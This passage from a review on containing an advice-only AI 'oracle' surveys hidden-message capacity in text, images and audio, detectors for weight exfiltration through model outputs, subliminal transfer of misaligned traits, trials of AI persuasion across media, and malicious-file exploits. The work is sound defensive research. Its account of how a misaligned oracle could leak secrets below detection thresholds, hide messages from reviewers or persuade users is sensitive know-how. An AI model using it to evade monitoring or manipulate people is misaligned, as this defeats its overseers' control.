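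"Unnoticed" is also a weaker standard here than Cachin's. Gowal and colleagues report that every method except SynthID did poorly when trained raters saw two almost identical pictures side by side and had to pick the watermarked one. But a person reviewing an oracle's diagram has no clean copy to compare it with, so the reviewer's task is much harder.

### Audio

The clearest rate for audio comes from *WavMark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which fitted up to 32 bits into one second of sound. More recent work has concentrated on making the watermark survive. The main obstacle is the neural codec, a learned compression program that reduces sound to a short series of codes and then synthesises new sound from them, losing whatever the codes don't represent.

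*NeuMark* (2026) compares audio watermarks after ordinary signal processing and after a neural codec has resynthesised the speech. Methods that alter the sound wave directly, such as WavMark, remain highly competitive after ordinary processing but degrade severely after resynthesis. Every method performs poorly when the audio is played faster or slower. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) finds the same weakness to resynthesis in existing methods, and achieves substantial robustness by placing the mark in a codec's internal representation of the sound. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to embed a 32-bit message in speech.

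Passing speech through a neural codec is roughly like paraphrasing text. Both keep the content and regenerate everything else, which in both cases held most of the hidden message.

### Comparing the payloads

| Modality | Source | Payload | In common units | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Park and colleagues | 32 bits in 200 tokens | about 210 bits per 1,000 words | 32% of messages whole after synonyms replace 10% of tokens |
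| Text | Park and colleagues | 64 bits in 500 tokens | about 170 bits per 1,000 words | 89% of messages whole without edits |
| Text | *MirrorMark* | 36 bits in 400 tokens | about 120 bits per 1,000 words | poor after paraphrasing |
| Image | Gowal and colleagues | 136 bits in 512 × 512 pixels | 136 bits per image | 99.59% of bits right across 30 alterations |
| Image | Petrov and colleagues | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits per image | similar to the smaller model it extends |
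| Image | *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* | 32,768 bits in 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 32,768 bits per image | tested against JPEG compression and noise |
| Audio | Chen and colleagues | 32 bits in 1 second | 32 bits per second | severe losses under neural codecs |
| Audio | Hu and colleagues | 32 bits in a speech recording | no rate per second | designed to withstand neural codecs |

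The units don't convert neatly, because a rate makes sense for text and speech, which have a length, but not for a picture. Dividing by the number of pixels doesn't help much, because Gowal and colleagues rescale each mark to fit the picture, so a bigger picture doesn't hold a longer message.

Comparing whole answers is more informative. Suppose the oracle describes the technician's network in 100 words. In writing, the description could hold about 21 hidden bits at the WeaveMark rate. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, it would last 40 seconds and could hold 1,280 bits at the WavMark rate. A single picture of the network could hold 136 bits with the SynthID variant or 1,024 with the larger model from Petrov and colleagues. Written text can therefore hide far less information than speech or images, at least for short answers. Speech from a fixed synthesiser keeps most of that advantage.

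### Code and diagrams

There is very little comparable evidence for code and diagrams. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that watermarking methods designed for prose worked badly on programs, because the language's grammar and the task often leave only one sensible next token. A token with no sensible alternative can't carry hidden information. Marking only the tokens where the model had a real choice worked better, but the resulting watermark shows only that a model wrote the program and carries no payload.

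The low figure for code covers only the instructions themselves, so it does not show that code is a safe modality. Programs also contain names, comments and spacing, which a programmer can vary freely without changing what the program does. Diagram markup has even more room for hidden information, because parts of the file never appear in the picture. Only the maximum file size limits the amount of such material, so a payload figure in bits would mean little. It matters more whether a person or program inspects the file's source as well as the picture.

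### Checking text against a trusted copy

If inspection can't find a well-hidden message, the operator can check whether the model produced the text. Rinberg and colleagues developed this approach to counter an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a language model and wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The attacker hides the weights in ordinary replies, a few bits at a time, and an outside accomplice collects them.

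The defence relies on the fact that a language model's choices are only pseudo-random. A number called the seed fixes all of them, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same reply. The system works as follows:

1. A gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. It runs its own clean copy of the model on them and works out which token should have come next at each position.
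4. It flags tokens that an honest server was unlikely to produce.

Step 4 is not trivial, because graphics chips add up numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently each time, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, and an attacker can use that tolerance to hide information. If the verifier would accept any of n tokens at a given position, the attacker can transmit at most log₂(n) bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. The same limit applies to an oracle that must choose from a list.

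The experiments used 500 real user prompts and four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could extract to below 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. This slows a theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

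The trusted server doesn't have to check every reply. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

About 2% of tokens were what Rinberg and colleagues call branching points, where rounding leaves the next token undetermined. They use a simplified model in which the attacker has two choices at each branching point and none elsewhere. The attacker could then hide roughly 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token reply, compared with at least 1,200 bits in unchecked prose. They caution that an attacker might find prompts with more branching points. The estimate also assumes that the accomplice doesn't know the seed.

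These are impressive numbers, but they depend on a demanding list of assumptions:

- The trusted server runs its code faithfully and doesn't itself leak.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose the seeds.
- No information escapes by other routes, such as the timing of replies.

A more basic limitation for an advice-only AI is that the scheme, as Rinberg and colleagues state, doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The trusted copy is the same model, so if the model has learned to hide messages in its answers, the copy will hide the same messages, every token will match and the check will pass. The method therefore protects an honest oracle from a dishonest server. It doesn't stop a misaligned oracle from hiding messages, although it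 does stop the oracle's accomplices from adding to its answers.

### Bulk theft and small secrets

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave open how to combine the scores over time. This matters because honest traffic is full of small discrepancies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. An alarm that sounds at the first odd token will soon sound on everyone. When they applied the earlier classification in that way, it raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream of 250 replies and missed every attack by their weaker attacker. (The choice to alarm at the first "dangerous" token was theirs, so this is a criticism of one way to use the classification.)

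Their own detector keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each reply multiplies the score by a factor that is above 1 if the reply contains a suspiciously large discrepancy and below 1 if it doesn't. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. They set the factors from 250 honest replies and prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring continues. The proof assumes that later traffic resembles the calibration replies, so the detector may need to be calibrated again if people start asking different kinds of questions.

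The experiments tested four models against two attackers. The weaker attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which of its changes will look like rounding errors. It sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the detector caught it in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. The detector flagged no honest streams.

The stronger attacker knows the seed and can keep to changes that pass for ordinary noise. Here the results varied a great deal by model:

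| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |

The last two models route each token through only some of their components, and their honest runs differ from each other more often and by wider margins. This makes it easier for an attacker to hide information in the differences. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the routing amplifies rounding errors, but four models are too few to establish this.

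They conclude that leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token could be too slow for stealing a whole model but fast enough for stealing small secrets. On their figures, an honest reply from Qwen3-30B-A3B averages about 280 tokens, so at 0.0304 bits per token each reply leaks about 8.5 bits. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 900 billion replies, while stealing a 128-bit encryption key would take about 15. The detector raised no alarm over 250 replies.

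Limits on outbound traffic protect large amounts of data, but for an oracle, small secrets are usually more worrying. A message to an accomplice, a password or an instruction to another AI system may need only a few hundred bits, and any rate limit that leaves the oracle useful will soon let that much through. Both papers cover only text, and image or audio answers would need their own version of the check.

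### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

All of these channels have a sender, a message and a recipient who knows how to read it, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an effect in *Subliminal Learning* that requires none of the three.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers, removed any output that contained anything else, and trained a second model, the student, on thousands of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers. Worse traits also passed to students this way. When the teacher was misaligned, students acquired some of its misalignment, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. Training on the teacher's code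 or written reasoning had the same effect, which makes this one of the few experiments on hidden information to include code.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model, or nearly the same one, and it generally disappeared with unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their content, can't move the student away from the teacher and will usually move it closer.

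Later work suggests that the effect is real but easily disrupted. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it largely to a few tokens where teacher models with different traits would have produced different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

The recipient in these experiments was a model in training. A technician who reads a list of numbers from an oracle that prefers owls won't become fond of owls, and neither will another AI system that only reads the list. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the trait did not pass. The finding therefore has little bearing on an oracle whose answers go only to people. It matters a good deal if a developer trains the oracle's next version on those answers, which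 is a common way to make new models. Narrowing the output then gives little protection, because the trait can pass through a list of numbers, which is about as plain as an answer can get. A reviewer who looked for a hidden message in the list would find nothing, since nobody put one there.

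## Randomised trials of persuasion by text, voice, image and video

Persuasion can work on any reader, unlike a hidden message, which needs a recipient who knows how to find it. An operator might hope to make an oracle less persuasive by limiting it to text, which has no face or tone of voice. This would help only if speech and pictures add much to what an AI can already do in text.

### AI against skilled humans in text

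*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with increasingly skilled people, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something other than politics. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between a group's average final rating and the control group's.

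The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions:

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
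| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. The best individual result, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average.

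The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. (The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 6.0 points if the comparison uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment, and 4.6 if it pools all three.)

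The fourth experiment measured behaviour, with a small amount of real money at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

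Most of this influence wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

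This is some comfort if the worry is that an oracle will gradually change public opinion, although people may consult an oracle every day and these trials didn't test repeated conversations about the same issue. It is much less comforting if the worry is a single decision, such as releasing an AI or wiring money to a stranger, because changing your mind five months later doesn't undo it.

### Shorter and slower text

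The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second. Elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The second experiment included a throttled AI, limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, to test whether these differences explained the AI's lead. It averaged about 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds.

The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

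Limiting message length does not solve the problem. The unthrottled AI had an effect of 13.9 points against the control group, and the throttled AI still had an effect of about 9.7, the same as the coached debating champions it tied with. The restriction cut the words in each message by about 80% but the persuasive effect by only about 30%. At about six messages per conversation, the throttled AI matched the champions with only about 350 words. Limiting an oracle to 55 words at a time would frustrate most of its users and still leave it highly persuasive.

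The throttled condition changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Shorter messages contain fewer arguments, and delays give readers time to think of objections. The participants' ratings suggest that having fewer arguments mattered more. Throttling lowered their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human. Still, an operator who imposed only the delay or only the word limit might not get the full 4.2-point effect.

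A stricter rule would limit the oracle to one message, with no conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A single 200-word message had an effect of 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversation with the same models added 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. The single message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

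### Claims, true and false

The number of factual claims is the best available explanation of why longer text persuades more. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the debater trials, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, being an AI made no clear difference. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation between groups, so something else that differs between them could be partly responsible.

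The 2025 experiments come closer to a direct test, because the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the participant's moral values and a listening technique used by canvassers both did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the AI information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so withholding such information from an oracle would remove very little of its influence.

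Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the throttled AI's persuasion by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and participants. It suggests that the first dozen claims matter more than the next two dozen. If so, a moderate limit on length would mostly remove the claims that matter least.

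Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments and rated 81% of them accurate. However, telling a model to rely on information reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Presumably a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

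The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. A Llama model told to use fabricated information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants were poor at detecting the false claims. In the debater trials, their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

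A fact-checker attached to an oracle would be worth having, but it would mainly protect users from false beliefs. The oracle could still choose which true facts to mention, and a long list of them may persuade just as well.

Training can also make a model more persuasive without lengthening its answers or adding output modalities. The 2025 study trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers who trained an oracle on how convinced its users felt might get a similar result unintentionally.

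Limiting an AI's claims may be less effective at preventing actions than at preventing changes of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In one of its studies, how much participants thought they had learned predicted changes in their attitudes (a correlation of 0.85) but not their behaviour (−0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and among the worst for changing behaviour, which included signing a petition. In the charity experiment, however, the AI raised donations by telling people what donating would achieve, so some kinds of information can still prompt action.

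For an oracle, action is usually the outcome that matters. Nobody has shown that the throttled AI would have raised less money.

### Video against its own transcript

Comparing media fairly is difficult because a typical video and a typical article differ in content. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, includes an experiment on immigration that compares text chatbots with 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates. A difference in persuasive effect between the two could come from the medium, the persuader, the length or the chance to reply.

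*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared each video with its own transcript. It tested 48 political advertisements and 24 popular clips about Covid-19 on 7,609 Americans. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or saw nothing.

The researchers asked participants whether they believed that the event in the message had really happened, such as Senator Bernie Sanders saying that public colleges should be free. They also asked whether participants agreed with the message itself. People often confuse the two, although someone can be sure that Sanders said this and still disagree with him.

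Video clearly raised belief in the event compared with the transcript, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first study and 0.28 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Its advantage for attitudes was only 0.08 and 0.11. The advantage was smaller for attitudes than for belief with every kind of message, and the largest attitude advantage for any clip was smaller than the smallest belief advantage.

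These differences can fairly be called "minimal" in absolute terms, but the text had small effects too. Reading a transcript changed attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, and video roughly doubled that. Video's true advantage over text may be smaller, because transcripts are clumsy to read and a proper article might persuade better.

The experiments also did not test whether video catches more people's attention as they scroll through a feed, because they gave everyone the message. David Rand, one of the researchers, raised this possibility to MIT News in *Is watching believing?*. Such an advantage would matter less for an oracle, whose user has asked a question and is waiting for the answer.

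Humans made all the videos. They show what moving pictures and sound add to a fixed message, but an AI could choose pictures to suit the message or the viewer, and this design does not measure the effect of doing so.

### Telling real speeches from fabricated ones

An oracle that can produce video could fabricate convincing evidence if people believe what they see. For example, it might show the technician a recording of a manager approving a change to the network. Such a fake may be harder to recognise than a fake transcript.

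*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. Participants judged whether speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or fabricated. The same speech could appear as a transcript, an audio clip, a silent video or a video with sound.

| Medium | Correct answers, first experiment | Correct answers, third experiment | Fakes that aroused suspicion when nobody mentioned fakes |
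|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13.0% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% |

Participants who read a transcript could do little better than the 50% expected from guessing when judging whether a politician had really given a speech, because they could consider only whether the words sounded like something the politician would say. Video with sound also let them check the voice, face and lip movements. Among 41,313 people who found the first experiment online and took part without being recruited, accuracy was 43% for transcripts and above 80% for video with sound.

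This doesn't contradict Wittenberg and colleagues, who tested how far people believed messages without asking them to pick out AI fakes. Video makes a genuine event more believable and gives viewers more chances to notice a poor fake, but that second effect shrinks as fakes get better. In the second experiment, participants recognised 83% of the fake videos of the two presidents that used a voice actor, but only 72% of those that used a synthetic voice. The third experiment's fakes all used synthetic voices, which probably explains part of its lower scores, although participants were also no longer told after each answer whether they were right.

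The fakes were made with methods available in 2023, so the accuracy figures for video are probably too high for current fakes. Accuracy for text can't fall much, since it is already close to chance.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to an oracle. In the fifth experiment, the researchers asked participants only what came to mind, which is closer to how people encounter recordings in ordinary life. Participants showed no sign of suspicion in about two thirds of the observations of fake videos. Suspicion of real speeches was low in every medium, between 5% and 9%, so people weren't doubting everything.

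Genuine footage can also make a fake voice more convincing. The fourth experiment used real footage of the two politicians, with the real voice half the time and an actor's the other half. Participants trusted the videos more, judging the voice to be an actor's in 45% of them compared with 55% of the audio clips. Accuracy was about 80% in both formats.

Banning video would remove a strong form of false evidence, but it would also remove clues that help people reject weak fakes. The ban still seems worthwhile if the alternative is a transcript, because few people would treat a typed quotation from an oracle as proof. If users did, the ban would not be worthwhile.

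### Still images and diagrams

A still image gives the viewer fewer clues than a video. Research reviewed by Groh and colleagues indicates that people rarely question whether an image is authentic, even when prompted to think about it, and that images can make disinformation more credible. In one experiment, people could not tell faces generated by StyleGAN2, an older image model, from the real photographs used to train it.

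An image can mislead without being fake or even relevant. Other studies in the same review found that photographs which provide no evidence for a false claim can still lead people to believe it, and to overestimate how much they know. An oracle might gain some credibility by putting a stock photograph of a tidy server room beside a false statement about backups, and a check for manipulated images would not flag the photograph.

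These findings support removing decorative pictures from an oracle's answers, since the user loses almost nothing. They don't transfer easily to diagrams, because the experiments on photographs didn't test them, and nobody takes a drawing of three boxes and two arrows as proof that an event occurred. If people are persuaded by claims, such a diagram should persuade only weakly, because it contains few claims and the technician can check each arrow. A dense chart could present dozens of claims at a glance, and it could mislead through its scale or choice of data even if every number in it was correct.

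### Voice against text

Trials that compare voice and text directly have given mixed results, and most of them measured something other than a change of opinion.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated AI assistant that answered either in text or in text with speech. Adding speech made the system seem more human and its information seem more accurate. This points to a risk of misplaced trust, since speech doesn't make an answer more accurate. But the participants who heard speech also had the text, so the trial measured the effect of adding speech to text, not of replacing text with speech.

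Two marketing experiments had opposite results. *Is voice really persuasive?* describes a trial with 450 people in which the text assistant seemed more human than the voice assistants, which improved attitudes to the brand and willingness to buy. Listening also took more mental effort, which could make people more aware of the sales attempt. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people received a camera recommendation, and voice persuaded them better than text when its intonation fitted what they already knew.

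The quality of the voice may explain the disagreement. Text can seem more human than a flat synthetic voice, but probably not more than a voice that stresses the right words. If so, older trials underestimate how persuasive current speech systems are, and the advantage of removing voice will grow as synthetic speech improves. But two experiments on consumer products are weak evidence for that prediction.

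Larger trials of spoken AI persuasion lack a text group. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model's voice with human voices in a survey of more than 3,800 Americans about party preferences. AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later the AI's effect was close to zero. Comparing these results with the debater trials can't show that AI persuades better than humans in text but worse in speech, because the models, topics and human opponents all differed.

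In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied spoken conversations with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some of the 616 participants spoke to a model instructed to defend one side, others spoke to a model with no assigned opinion, and a control group only recorded their own views. The instructions didn't tell the model to persuade anyone, and they limited each reply to 125 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words.

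Both assigned positions moved participants in the expected direction, and the pro-feminist position moved them further. The model with no assigned position also moved them towards feminism, apparently because of a slant it acquired in training. This matters for oracles because it means a model can shift opinions without a hostile goal or an instruction to argue. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions changed.

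*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in both text and audio. Both versions moved beliefs more than a control conversation did. The audio group had only 24 people, who also saw a transcript as they talked, so the experiment can't show whether speech persuades better than text.

The sound of a voice may matter less than one might expect when the content is fixed. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that all followed the same prompt but had either a male or a female voice. Overall, the two voices were equally persuasive, although agents with female voices did worse when they argued for positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The experiment varied only the gender of the voice and didn't compare speech with text.

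### Four weeks of voice or text

A voice might influence people slowly, by making them attached to the system, and a ten-minute conversation would not reveal this. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks.

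People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than text users. The difference in dependence was about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These benefits faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than equally heavy text users.

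Comparing people at equal usage is reasonable, but it leaves out any effect the medium has by changing how long people use the chatbot. Voice caused people to use it for longer, and longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence in every group. Heavy users may have been lonelier for other reasons, so this association doesn't prove that the extra minutes did harm. The trial therefore doesn't clearly show whether text is safer.

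The topic may matter as much as the medium. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same four-week trial and found that people came to prefer an AI to a human for discussing personal issues, but only when their conversations turned personal. An oracle for network engineering that refuses to discuss its user's private life might avoid most of this effect, whether or not it can speak.

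### Removing a medium or limiting the words

Only some of these comparisons used AI, and the clearest measurement of what a medium adds is not among them:

| Comparison | Source | Who or what made the material | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, instant text and short, slow text | Hackenburg and colleagues | AI | Short, slow text persuaded by 4.2 points less |
| Conversation and one 200-word message | Hackenburg and colleagues | AI | One message persuaded by 2.9 to 3.6 points less |
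| Video and transcript | Wittenberg and colleagues | Humans | Transcript persuaded by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations less |
| Real and fabricated speeches in several media | Groh and colleagues | Humans and AI | Fakes were hardest to recognise in text |
| Text with and without speech | *Believing Anthropomorphism* | Simulated AI | Information seemed less accurate without speech |
| Voice and text assistants | *Is voice really persuasive?* | Virtual assistants | Text did better |
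| Voice and text assistants | *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* | Conversational agents | Voice with fitting intonation did better |
| Four weeks of voice or text | Fang and colleagues | AI | People spent longer with voice; no measure of persuasion |

The results for throttling and video use different units but can be roughly compared. If people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, replacing video with a transcript reduces persuasion by 2.4 to 3.3 points. Shortening and slowing an AI's text reduced it by 4.2 points, a somewhat larger effect on this measure.

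As a proportion of the original effect, replacing video with text removed more than throttling did, roughly half of a small effect compared with about 30% of a large one. An operator needs to know whether video adds a fixed few points to any message or multiplies the effect of the words. If it adds a few points, video would make little difference to an AI that already moves people by 14 points. If it doubles the effect, it would matter more than any word limit yet tested. A trial could settle this by having the same AI make the same arguments in text and on video.

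Removing speech could even make an oracle more persuasive. At 150 words a minute, the unthrottled AI's average reply would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to six of those. The spoken conversations in the study by Frantzi and colleagues averaged about 1,310 words from both speakers, while in the debater trials the AI alone wrote about 1,900. The limit on reply length accounts for some of that difference, but speech also slows the flow of claims, so an operator who replaces it with unlimited text lets the AI present them faster.

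The evidence for limiting the words is therefore stronger than the evidence for removing voice. Experiments with AI have measured how limiting the words affects persuasion, while the trials of voice disagree about whether it makes a message more or less persuasive. Removing video and decorative pictures probably helps a little, mainly because the oracle could use them to fabricate convincing evidence. An operator can both limit the words and remove the images, but the throttled AI was already restricted to text and still matched the coached debaters. Reducing persuasion much further would probably require controlling what the oracle may say, for example by having it choose from a list of prepared answers so that it can't add claims of its own.

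## Vulnerability records for document, image and audio files

Limiting what an oracle says doesn't prevent a file it produces from exploiting a flaw in the program that opens it. If the technician's network diagram is a PDF, for example, the file could exploit a flaw in the viewer to take over the computer.

Software companies publish notices called security advisories when they fix flaws in how their programs parse files, and public catalogues give each flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. People crafted the files used in all the attacks in these records. The records show what such a file can do to a parser, but they don't by themselves show that an AI's answers could do the same.

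### Why opening a file can be dangerous

A plain text file contains little more than characters, but a PDF can also hold fonts, forms, scripts and photographs compressed in several ways. A program that opens PDFs needs a parser for each of these. Much of that code is written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to check that data fits into the memory set aside for it.

An image file can understate the size of the picture inside it. The parser reserves memory for the stated size and starts copying. If it doesn't check the picture's actual size, it writes past the end of that memory, over whatever the program kept there. This is an out-of-bounds write. It usually crashes the program, but a skilled attacker can sometimes choose the data so that the program runs the attacker's instructions, which advisories call arbitrary code execution.

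Active content, such as JavaScript in a PDF or macros in an Office document, can do damage without any memory error. Macros automate jobs such as filling in a spreadsheet, but attackers abused them so often that in 2022 Microsoft began blocking them by default in files from the internet.

### Documents

Attackers exploited a flaw in Adobe's Acrobat Reader for about five months before Adobe fixed it in April 2026. The flaw was in the handling of JavaScript, and it let a crafted PDF run code with the user's own permissions (Help Net Security, *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild*, 2026). Adobe (2026) confirmed the attacks. The victim had to open the file, and Adobe lowered the severity score from 9.6 to 8.6 out of 10 for that reason, according to Expert Insights' *Adobe’s PDF Reader Had an Active Zero-Day for Five Months* (2026). This requirement does little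 to protect an oracle's user, who asked for the file and will almost certainly open it.

In January 2026, Microsoft issued an emergency fix, outside its monthly schedule, for a flaw that let a malicious document bypass one of Office's security features. Cisco Talos (2026) reports that the victim had to open the document and that viewing it in the preview pane was not enough. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

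Many serious flaws never reach that list. In September 2026, for example, Adobe fixed another batch of flaws in Acrobat, some of them critical, and knew of no attacks that used them (Adobe, 2026).

### Images

Phones and messaging apps often decode a picture as soon as it arrives, so a malicious image can infect a device without any action by its owner. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found such an attack on a Saudi activist's phone and named it FORCEDENTRY. The spyware company NSO Group had used it since at least February 2021 to infect Apple devices through iMessage.

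FORCEDENTRY targeted Apple's image library, but Apple described the flaw as involving a "maliciously crafted PDF". The code that draws pictures overlaps with the code that draws documents, so a rule that lets an oracle send images but not documents may separate the two less cleanly than an operator expects.

Flaws in a software library can also spread to the products that use it. Google's libwebp, which decodes the WebP images common on websites, had a memory error in 2023 that a crafted web page could exploit. GCVE's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) marks attacks on the flaw as confirmed. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates it as requiring some user action, but Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* links it to an NSO Group attack on iPhones that needed no click. Whether a victim has to do anything can depend as much on the app that uses the library as on the library itself.

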